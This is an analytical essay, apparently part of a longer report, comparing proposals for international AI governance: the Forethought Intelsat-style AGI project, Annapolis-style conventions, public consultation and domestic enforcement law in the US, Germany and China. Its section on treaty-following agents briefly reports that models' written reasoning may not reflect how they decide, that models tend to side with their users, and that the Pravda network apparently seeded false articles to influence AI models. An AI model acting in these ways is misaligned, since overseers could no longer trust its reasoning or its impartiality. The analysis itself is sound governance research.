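*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end up governing the world without anyone having planned it. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

The project first has to decide whom the AGI should obey. The obvious choice is to write down how it should behave and let the project's own board decide wherever the text is unclear or needs changing. The board then controls the AGI and any systems the AGI builds. If AI then improves very quickly, in what Forethought calls an intelligence explosion, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains an advantage over everyone else that it could use to automate the economy, disarm other countries and stop rivals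 from catching up. The board would then decide what happens next, even if its members had planned only to run a research programme.

Any of these steps could fail. The first assumes that developers know how to make AGI follow instructions. The second depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and whether the project can manage without outsiders such as chip suppliers. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but says nobody knows how large it would be. It also thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because the company's own government could seize it. A government's project would face threats only from other governments, which might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got a copy of the model.

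Forethought tentatively prefers a project led by several democracies, since each could object if another turned authoritarian. But by its own argument, such a coalition would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country, because it would have more military power and could control the whole chip supply chain.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The model for this coalition is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the usual ones, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes.

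Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have about 760 million people, or 9 per cent of humanity. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to everyone else, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding alone. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

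Countries' votes depend on how many shares they own. The United States gets 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, mainly those that do not train the most advanced models without permission. Other countries and companies can buy the last 23 per cent, but companies' shares carry no votes. With its majority, the United States could settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as what values to train into the AGI or when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

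The condition about founders matters more than it seems to. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, at most 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the American part of those would be at least

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent

The United States would have just over two-thirds of the votes, so it could make even major decisions alone if it did not also need the support of five other founders. Forethought's draft treaty text leaves out the requirement for other founders' support and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

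The design also relies on physical checks to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could switch them off. If technically possible, engineers would encrypt the finished model and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use it until six founders agreed.

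Members could train other models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the organisation's approval. That is a thousand times the limit in the two full draft treaties, because Forethought wants to control AGI rather than prevent it. Two-thirds of the votes could also amend the founding treaty, so Forethought's project would be a treaty organisation with at least one of the constitutional features on the checklist.

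The founding treaty would be provisional. Members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat made this kind of transition successfully. An American company held 61 per cent of the votes under the interim agreement of 1964, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member at 40 per cent. But satellites gave nobody the power to refuse a new agreement. If Forethought is right about the intelligence explosion, whoever controlled the AGI project could ignore the deadline.

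In a companion proposal, Forethought would have governments bargain before anyone has that much power. The United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once a panel of experts found that an intelligence explosion was about to start. Countries that also paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft a series of treaties on matters from new weapons to the rights of digital beings. The United States would probably still have the final say, because Forethought considers giving other countries more power "much less politically feasible". The convention that wrote the US Constitution took almost four months, so one month would be very little time, even if delegates arrived with drafts and had AI systems to help them.

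### The Annapolis model

In September 1786 delegates from five American states met at Annapolis to discuss trade, and called for that much larger convention, which opened in Philadelphia the next year. Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention…*, want governments to repeat this process. As few as seven countries from different parts of the world would start it, attract dozens more and convene a constituent assembly for AI and digital communications. The assembly's charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it. The United States and China could join at any time, perhaps with somewhat more voting power than the others.

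*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, a text from the same campaign, proposes weighting assembly votes by population and economic output at first. If the two factors counted equally, China and the United States would each have around 15 to 17 per cent of the votes, so neither could block a two-thirds decision alone. Members would also share an AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion, which is meant to make membership worthwhile before the superpowers join.

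The US Constitution has limits as a precedent because it bound only the states that ratified it. North Carolina and Rhode Island had not ratified it when George Washington took office in April 1789. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, days after the Senate voted to cut off its trade. Guerreschi and Savio do not specify whether their charter would bind a participant that rejected it. Suppose twenty countries take part and thirteen ratify. If the charter binds only the thirteen, the 65 per cent rule works like the clause in many treaties that sets how many countries must ratify before the treaty takes effect. If it binds all twenty, the other seven must have agreed to that beforehand, and that agreement would itself be a treaty.

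Rufo Guerreschi, an advocate of the Annapolis model, no longer counts on starting without the superpowers. In late 2025 his organisation, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, turned from recruiting many states to lobbying people who might persuade President Trump to lead an AI treaty with China. Guerreschi now argues that even a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would not matter unless the United States and China signed it. His coalition is tiny, spending about $7,500 a month, so its decisions are weak evidence of what governments will do.

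### A constitution by mass consultation

In the Noema essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes starting with the public instead of governments. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them and what it should never do. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. The public would then debate the draft online, with AI systems moderating. If time allowed, citizens' assemblies and referendums would follow in as many countries as possible, and a global assembly, probably convened by the United Nations, could ratify, change or replace the text.

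Small parts of this have already worked. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. A company can evidently gather opinions quickly and train a model on them, but neither exercise gave the public any power over the company.

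Landemore acknowledges that the models doing the summarising are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent and understated how much people's moral views differ. Having several models check each other would help, but the AI companies would still control all of them and run the consultation about their own rules.

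The result would be a constitution in name only and would bind states less firmly than a treaty does. Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which governments and campaigners cite. She still expects countries that refused it to lose diplomatic credibility and perhaps access to chips. Governments later turned the 1948 Declaration into two binding treaties, but these took effect only in 1976.

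The legal scholars Albert and Frazier also see room for AI in some steps of writing a constitution, provided that people take part to the degree each step requires. Other drafters have barely addressed who those people are. In *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues propose a Global Governance Council that could intervene when AGI posed an imminent threat. They say a "transparent democratic process" would form the council, but they do not explain who would vote or who would organise the election. Kelsen made the same complaint about the Chicago draft.

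Giving an AI system a share in government would be harder still to justify. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a superintelligence with a narrow task, such as verifying treaty compliance. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for using it. Better tools might reveal how a superintelligence reasons, but Rost concludes that the arrangement would fail Rawls's test if people still could not follow the reasoning. Human inspectors who used AI to search power logs would avoid this problem if they could check the results themselves.

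### Could a treaty supply the same advantages?

One argument for a constitution is that it could give an AI body direct authority over companies, though a treaty could do this too. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a few private firms are already writing the rules under which people will read, deliberate and decide, and that citizens have no say in them. Euratom, which rests on a treaty, can command companies directly because its members' courts enforce European law. An AI treaty could give its body the same authority if the courts where the companies operate were willing to cooperate.

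Constitutions also limit the governments they create. Germany's Basic Law, for example, bars any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. A treaty can also protect its basic rules from a majority. Under *Article XIV* of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, a single member can block any change to an article's purpose or to the voting rules. This protects each government from the others, but the parties to a treaty can still change anything if they all agree. The veto would not protect the public if every government agreed to let the agency read private messages in search of banned research. Under a constitution, a court might strike down that change, or voters might reject it in a referendum.

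Most international bodies offer little protection to the people they harm. UN peacekeepers almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but American judges dismissed the case because the UN has legal immunity. If an AI body wrongly accused an engineer of secret research, similar immunity could block the engineer's lawsuit.

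States have closed parts of this gap by treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights lets individuals take their governments to a court in Strasbourg. A company with a contract from the International Seabed Authority to explore or mine the deep seabed can take a dispute with the Authority to a special chamber in Hamburg, though the chamber cannot strike down the Authority's rules. The EU's court can annul acts of EU institutions. An AI treaty could include a list of rights and a court with all these powers, if governments were willing to let judges overrule the body they had set up.

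Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 typically lasted less than twenty years. The UN Charter, a treaty, has lasted more than eighty. This history gives little support to supporters' further expectation that a constitution would last longer than a treaty.

### Concentrated power without a public

The gravest danger is that the new body could become too powerful for anyone to restrain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an international AI laboratory as potentially one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history. In the worst case, an oppressive government could use it to gain a monopoly on the technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member.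 Guerreschi reports that many people would rather take an even chance on superintelligence than accept a treaty that might turn into an authoritarian dystopia.

The alternatives concentrate power as well. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a successful American superintelligence project would leave democracy dependent on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* instead proposes letting investors around the world buy shares in AI companies that work under government rules. This would spread the profits, but foreign shareholders would have little influence over the government that made the rules.

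Most of this danger comes from building AGI inside the common body. An inspectorate that counts chips and reads power logs has no superintelligence to misuse. It could leak secrets, or favour one country's companies if it also granted licences, but member governments could respond by withholding money or by barring inspectors, as Iran has done. A constitution that made the body's orders supreme and forbade members to leave would remove much of that protection, so it would need strong courts from the start.

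Courts also need a public that will object when a government ignores them, and an AI body would have none of its own. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, criticises writing about what "we" should do about AI, because the word hides the differences between states, international institutions and companies. In some countries, the public might not defend constitutional limits. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join its project, the figure was 31 per cent. Forethought uses this to argue against a global democracy, but 31 per cent is also high for the founding public of a possible world government.

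### One institution or many

Governments also have to decide whether AI needs one main institution or several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the two using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. It uses "centralisation" to mean how far a subject falls under a single institution. This meaning is narrower than Kelsen's and does not specify the institution's legal form.

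A single institution has more influence than several separate ones and costs less to take part in. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate institutions can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are strong greenhouse gases. Its members did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Poorer countries and campaign groups also struggle to send people to every meeting when there are many institutions.

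The main drawback of a single institution is that large agreements take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. From 1986, 125 countries needed 91 months to negotiate a 38 per cent cut. If developers needed only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, as in the earlier example, after 91 months a run of about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP would do what had taken 10²⁶ FLOP when the talks began. Negotiators can get more countries to join by asking less of them, but those countries may not stay. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left twice.

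A single institution also gives lobbyists one target, although powerful companies and states can afford to send delegates to many institutions. A badly designed institution may survive for decades and block better ones, which Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation as safeguards. Forethought's provisional treaty has both, but a constitution that was hard to change would lose much of this protection.

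Much of the later work starts from the many institutions that already exist. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a study of more than a hundred that found no hierarchy and little division of labour among them. It also interprets WAICO through research on states that build new institutions because they dislike the existing ones. Scholefield and colleagues report that some scholars consider strengthening the existing institutions more realistic than creating a new central body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that a lasting global regime is possible and expects private governance organisations to work across borders more easily than governments.

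*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes a more positive case for having many institutions, based on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage water and fisheries without a single authority. But the people in Ostrom's successful cases could usually see how much water or fish their neighbours took, while a government cannot see what its rival's chips are calculating.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that overlapping institutions govern commercial AI, but not that they govern military and strategic AI, where opposed security blocs pursue incompatible aims. Compute monitoring would have to cover both kinds of AI. Two standards bodies can issue different rules for labelling AI products without much harm. But if Pax Silica and WAICO each kept its own register of chips, neither would have a right to inspect the other side's data centres, which its members would most want to see.

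## Would the body's decisions bind companies inside member states?

Companies own most of the chips that an AI body would want to count, and the data centres that house them. Treaties normally create duties only for governments, so an inspector's legal right to enter a data centre would have to come from the law of the country where it stands. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Its members must stop private parties on their territory from making or using chemical weapons. Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) explains that the convention did not apply directly inside the United States, so Congress passed a statute to give it effect there.

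Countries differ widely in how they give an international body's decisions legal force at home. The same decision by an AI agency could bind a Dutch company within days and have no legal effect on its American competitor.

### How the United States joins an agreement

The United States enters an international agreement through either a treaty or an executive agreement, according to *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress (Mulligan, 2023). For a treaty, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

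Executive agreements come in two main kinds. Both houses of Congress authorise or approve a congressional-executive agreement by ordinary majorities, as they did when the United States joined the World Trade Organization. A president makes a sole executive agreement using only the president's constitutional powers. Presidents use executive agreements more often than treaties, according to Emory Libraries.

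A practical advantage of using a congressional-executive agreement for an AI body is that Congress can approve the agreement and pass the rules for companies in the same bill. After the Senate approves a treaty, those rules usually need a separate bill, which the House of Representatives can reject.

### Why a promise to comply was not enough

Texas sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. Nobody had told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans in this way and had to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

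In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions in cases to which it is a party. The judges read this as a promise that the government would act later, which gave courts nothing to enforce. A treaty becomes law in American courts only if Congress passes a statute implementing it, or if the treaty is "self-executing", meaning that its text shows it was meant to apply directly and the Senate approved it on that basis. The judges added that Medellín's side had not identified any country that treated the international court's judgments as binding in its own courts.

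The president could not supply the missing law either, because Congress is responsible for turning an international duty into domestic law. The government pointed out that presidents had long settled private claims against foreign governments through executive agreements. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this practice covered a narrow set of cases and did not extend to reopening criminal judgments in state courts. The United States remained bound under international law, but Texas executed Medellín that August.

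### A company refuses to stop

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that bans unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the treaty's agency then lowers the limit to 10²⁵. A company in Texas is forty days into a hundred-day run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 10,400 H100-type chips. It has no licence and refuses to stop.

If Congress has passed no statute and the treaty is not self-executing, the company wins easily. The agency's decision binds the US government, but a judge has no American law to apply to the company, and after *Medellín* the president cannot create such a law by memorandum. The agency would gain little by taking its order to an American court, since American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments that order private parties to do or stop doing something. A self-executing treaty would strengthen the government's case on the original limit, though American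 courts still expect a statute before sending anyone to prison.

If Congress passed a statute telling the Commerce Department to enforce "the treaty", the company would rely on *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. They also decided that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency permitted the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance. The NRDC, an environmental group,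 sued.

The court held that the parties' decisions were not "law" that a federal court could enforce, even though Congress had told the agency to act consistently with the protocol. The protocol provided only that the parties would later agree on critical uses, so the judges called it an "agreement to agree". They imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If the three governments later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think that American law had changed.

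The judges also worried that treating later decisions as law would raise a constitutional problem, because Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president and the Senate. They avoided ruling on this by reading the decisions as political commitments. One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, stressed in a separate opinion that the ruling was limited, because the decisions filled a gap in the protocol and did not interpret its words. He left open whether an international tribunal's judgment might bind American courts if the United States had agreed to accept it.

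The Texas company could therefore lose. The Montreal Protocol has a second procedure, called adjustment, that lets the parties tighten a phase-out timetable without a formal amendment. Congress included adjustments in its definition of the protocol, and the D.C. Circuit distinguished them from the decisions at issue in the case before it. An AI statute could likewise define the limit as "10²⁶ FLOP, or any lower figure the agency adopts". The company would reply that Congress cannot give this power to a foreign body. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate very broadly to American agencies, most recently in a 2025 ruling on telephone subsidies, but it has never decided how far Congress can delegate to an international one. When Congress ordered the end of methyl bromide, it cautiously tied the timetable to the protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998", so that later tightening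 would not apply automatically.

The safest statute would tell the Commerce Department to issue an American rule whenever the agency lowered the limit. The company could still sue, but it would be challenging an ordinary regulation. Such rules usually take many months because the department must publish a draft and answer comments, and the Texas run will end in sixty days. Congress could allow emergency rules that take effect at once. But the department, rather than the agency, would then bind the company, and a president who disliked the new limit might tell the department to wait.

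Congress can also override an earlier treaty by passing a statute that conflicts with it, as ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains. Judges try to reconcile the two texts where they can. If they can't, American courts apply the statute, although the United States then breaks its promise to the other parties.

### A poisoned doorknob

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a federal conviction under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond, of Pennsylvania, had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Local crime is mainly a matter for the states, and the Court found no clear indication that Congress had meant the statute to cover an offence like this one.

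The same rule could limit how an AI statute applies to small clusters. The two full draft treaties would require registration of clusters larger than 16 H100s. A student with twenty H100s in a garage might argue that Congress had meant to regulate only data centres, so the statute should expressly cover private individuals and small clusters.

Three justices in *Bond* would have gone further and limited what Congress can do under a treaty. This matters less for AI because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty. That power was not at issue in *Bond*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. Large training runs depend on chips, electricity and customers from many states, so Congress could almost certainly regulate them under its commerce power.

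### Foreign inspectors on private premises

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objected. They could get one without suspecting a violation if they had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan. The Court exempts a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, from the warrant requirement, but in 2015 it declined to add hotels.

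The Senate applied these rules to the OPCW when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, American officials must get a warrant of this kind. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, which must rest on evidence of a probable violation. The Senate also required that samples stay in the United States for analysis. Under the implementing statute, the president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. If the United States attached the same conditions to an AI treaty, inspectors could examine power logs on site but might not be able to take copies back to headquarters, and the president could keep them out of military clusters.

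Permanent monitoring is harder to fit into American law than a single inspection, because a warrant normally covers one search. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property from farms by making them admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. But the Court said governments could still require reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit. An AI statute could use this exception by giving operating permits only to data centres that accepted cameras and power meters.

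A foreign inspector who only reports what she sees probably raises no further constitutional problem. If she could order a company to switch off its chips, the company would argue that she was exercising government power without holding an American office. An American official could accompany her and give the order himself, but he could also refuse to give it.

### The same decision in Germany

German law makes it easier to give an international body direct authority. Under Article 59 of the Basic Law, parliament approves important treaties by statute, which gives them the rank of ordinary federal law. Article 24 also lets the federation transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by ordinary statute. The European Patent Office, which is not an EU body, already uses such powers. When it grants a patent for Germany, German competitors have to respect it without any further decision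 by a German authority.

If the German statute had transferred the power to set training limits, the agency's new figure could bind a company in Munich as soon as it took effect. The company's best argument would concern its basic rights, because Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts transfers of power only if the organisation protects those rights to a standard broadly comparable with the Basic Law's. None of the drafted AI treaties provides a court that could annul the agency's decisions, so the company might win, and the treaty would have to be redrafted to fix the problem. Inspectors would face fewer obstacles in Germany than in Texas. The Basic Law's protection of the home also covers business premises, but since 1971 the Constitutional Court has allowed officials to enter them during business hours if a statute permits it for a specific purpose.

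Article 23 of Germany's Basic Law governs transfers of powers to the European Union and has stricter conditions. It may also apply to transfers to a body outside the EU that is closely tied to the EU. In 2017 the Bundestag approved a European patent court with about 35 members present, all in favour. The Constitutional Court struck down the approval in 2020 because the transfer changed the Basic Law in substance and so needed the votes of two-thirds of all members. The Bundestag voted again with the required majority, and the patent court opened in June 2023. A European AI agency could need the same two-thirds majority.

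Germany might not join an AI treaty alone, because the EU already regulates the largest models through the AI Act. If the EU also joined, its law on direct effect would help determine whether the body's decisions bound German companies. In *Sevince* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that a Turkish worker could rely on decisions by a council set up under the Community's agreement with Turkey. The court treated a treaty body's later decisions as part of European law, nearly the opposite of the American ruling on methyl bromide. Imposing duties on a company through such a decision would go further than *Sevince*, and the EU would probably pass its own regulation first.

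### The same decision in China

China's constitution lets the Standing Committee of the legislature ratify treaties but does not specify what rank they have in Chinese law. Some statutes require courts to apply a treaty in a particular field, and elsewhere the government implements treaty duties through regulations. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, and it has since admitted OPCW inspectors hundreds of times. Under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, treaties must not conflict with the constitution, and their application must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. The government could readily cite these conditions against any of the body's decisions it opposed.

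A Chinese company that broke the new limit would have little chance of defying its own government. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its main app. A year later the regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion. Chinese courts can review many official decisions, but the law on suing the government excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. If the Chinese government wanted to stop the training run, it could probably do so faster than the US government could.

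The agency would have almost no other way to reach the company. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An international inspectorate might not count as either, but few Chinese managers would want to test this. A government with that much control over a company can also tell it to hide a cluster, so China's ability to enforce a limit quickly is not evidence that it is doing so. An American or German company can successfully resist its government, which slows enforcement but also makes it harder for the government to organise a secret breach.

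### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a method that would depend less on national courts. States would build their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to follow instructions unless an action would violate a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty clauses that might apply and consider their possible meanings. If the text was unclear, it could consult rulings by the treaty's arbitration body. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse to act if that risk was above an agreed level.

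An agent of this kind that could look up the treaty's latest annexes might apply a lower training limit on the day the agency adopted it, without waiting for Congress. In countries where treaties need a statute, it would then be unclear which limit the agent should follow. After a decision like the one on methyl bromide, the treaty limit could be 10²⁵ FLOP while the limit in American law was still 10²⁶. The article suggests that agents could often follow the treaty text anyway, treating it as a technical standard. The government would then have agents that refused to do things its own law allowed. That is the purpose of the scheme, but a president might object to it.

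For the proposal to work, states would have to agree which agents the treaty covered, since a government could otherwise give a forbidden job to another department's agents. The treaty should also make each state responsible for what its agents do. Above all, each side would need a way to check that the other's agents ran with the treaty built in. The article suggests the proposal could lead to fewer intrusive inspections, but somebody would still have to check the software, perhaps in the same data centres that governments are reluctant to open.

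The technical objections are serious, and the article accepts that today's agents are too unreliable for the job. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law and then fail to use it. Training also tends to make models agree with their users, so an American agent and a Chinese one might each interpret the treaty to suit its own government. Outsiders could plant false evidence of how states interpret the treaty. The article cites the pro-Russian Pravda network, which published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. It also cites tests in which leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time.

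The proposal's largest gap is private companies, because it concentrates on agents that states deploy. The Texas company's agents would have to obey the treaty only if American law required it, so Congress would still need to pass a statute. Even then, the company's engineers could start the run themselves. Treaty-following agents seem most useful as an addition to inspections of government projects, where national courts are least likely to help.

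### Would a constitution remove these obstacles?

Even if a constitution for AI declared that the agency's rules apply directly to companies and override national law, a US judge would first ask whether the US Constitution, which she has sworn to uphold, allowed her to apply the new one. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's leading opinion stated that no agreement with another country can free the government from the US Constitution's limits. Calling the agreement a constitution would not change this, so the US Constitution's rules on searches, property and lawmaking would still protect companies.

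The United States would probably have to amend its own constitution to give the agency secure and direct authority over American companies. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. The most recent one took effect in 1992, and Congress had proposed it in 1789. Anyone with that much support could more easily get a treaty through the Senate and a statute through both houses, and have the Commerce Department issue the agency's limits as American rules. This would bind companies to almost the same extent, though the US government would keep final authority over the rules.

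Other countries have changed their constitutions before joining international bodies. Ireland did so by referendum in 1972 to enter the European Communities, and France added an article in 1999 to accept the International Criminal Court. Both bodies were created by treaty. The amendments were necessary because of the powers those bodies held, and a founding constitution that granted the same powers would have required them too.

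Some countries would not need to amend their constitutions. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, decisions of international institutions that can bind everyone take effect once they are published, and they override conflicting statutes. An agency created by an ordinary treaty could therefore give binding orders to the lithography company ASML. Germany can transfer many powers to an international body under Article 24 of its constitution, but its Constitutional Court held in 2009 that joining a European federal state would require a new German constitution, adopted by the people. A world constitution limited to AI might not require one. China's legislature could amend its constitution with a two-thirds vote, which would be easy if the Communist Party's leaders wanted it, but no Chinese law would let a court hold them to the change.

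## How do the two forms cope with change, breach and exit?

When a country amends its constitution or passes a statute to join an AI body, it agrees to a particular set of rules that will soon be out of date. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, with developers needing a third as many operations each year, a run of about 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP would do after five years what took 10²⁶ FLOP when states agreed on the limit. Somebody therefore has to be able to lower the limit. But a government that can neither refuse a lower limit nor leave has permanently given up control of its AI industry, and few would join on those terms. The founders could reassure governments by making the limit hard to change, though it would then become outdated, or by making exit easy, though a government may then leave as soon as the limit becomes a burden.

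### Framework conventions

A framework convention, as in Jianyun Huang's proposal, settles goals, general duties and permanent organs but leaves the hardest questions to later protocols, which each state may decline to join. The legal researchers Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that this may be the most workable form for AI. The United States, China and their partners could all join while the duties were still vague, instead of founding rival regimes. Negotiators could then write the detailed rules once they knew more about the technology. A detailed treaty written too early might leave states with bad rules for decades, because they rarely manage to amend treaties with many members.

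The drawback of a framework convention is that its protocols can take many years to follow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. Two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol was much faster, taking effect four months after the ozone convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

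Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. Where states already agree, the convention would contain detailed duties and some means of checking them from the start. It would also list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and could make access to markets depend on compliance. This would help with delay, but members could negotiate without ever reaching agreement. The nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promised in 1968 to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, and they still have nuclear weapons. A compute limit is also among the issues on which Washington and Beijing agree least, so it would probably be left to a protocol.

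### Lowering a limit by vote

A compute threshold can be updated faster if it is in an annex that members can change by vote. Whether the change binds a government that voted against it depends on the treaty. Changes to the OPCW's lists of chemicals bind every party. In the International Whaling Commission, a three-quarters majority can change catch limits, but a government that objects within 90 days is exempt. Norway objected to the Commission's 1982 vote to halt commercial whaling, and its whalers still hunt lawfully. If an AI treaty allowed this kind of opt-out, the countries with the largest training runs would have the most reason to use it.

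Parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) cannot opt out of its adjustments, which tighten controls on chemicals already listed. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds all parties six months after the official notice. Originally, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the largest users. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this rule with a collective veto for each of the two groups. An AI treaty could similarly give one collective veto to countries with many chips and another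 to countries with few.

The parties adjusted the Montreal Protocol at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, in practice by consensus. The 1987 text would only have halved the use of the main CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. After the adjustments, developed countries had to end all but essential uses by 1996. Industry had found substitutes by then, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so governments had less reason to resist tighter limits than they might have with AI.

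The procedure is quick for a treaty but slow compared with AI progress. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the change took about fourteen months. At the assumed rate of progress, developers would by then need 3.6 times fewer operations for the same result. Adjustments also cannot add new chemicals, so the parties needed an amendment in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons. That amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty built this way could lower its training limit by vote, but would need new ratifications to cover the compute that companies use to run finished models.

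Constitutions usually avoid the problem by leaving such numbers to ordinary legislation. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is in the AI Act, and the European Commission can change it without amending the Union's founding treaties. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority of governments objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. No member state can opt out. A treaty could give an AI body the same procedure.

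### Leaving a treaty

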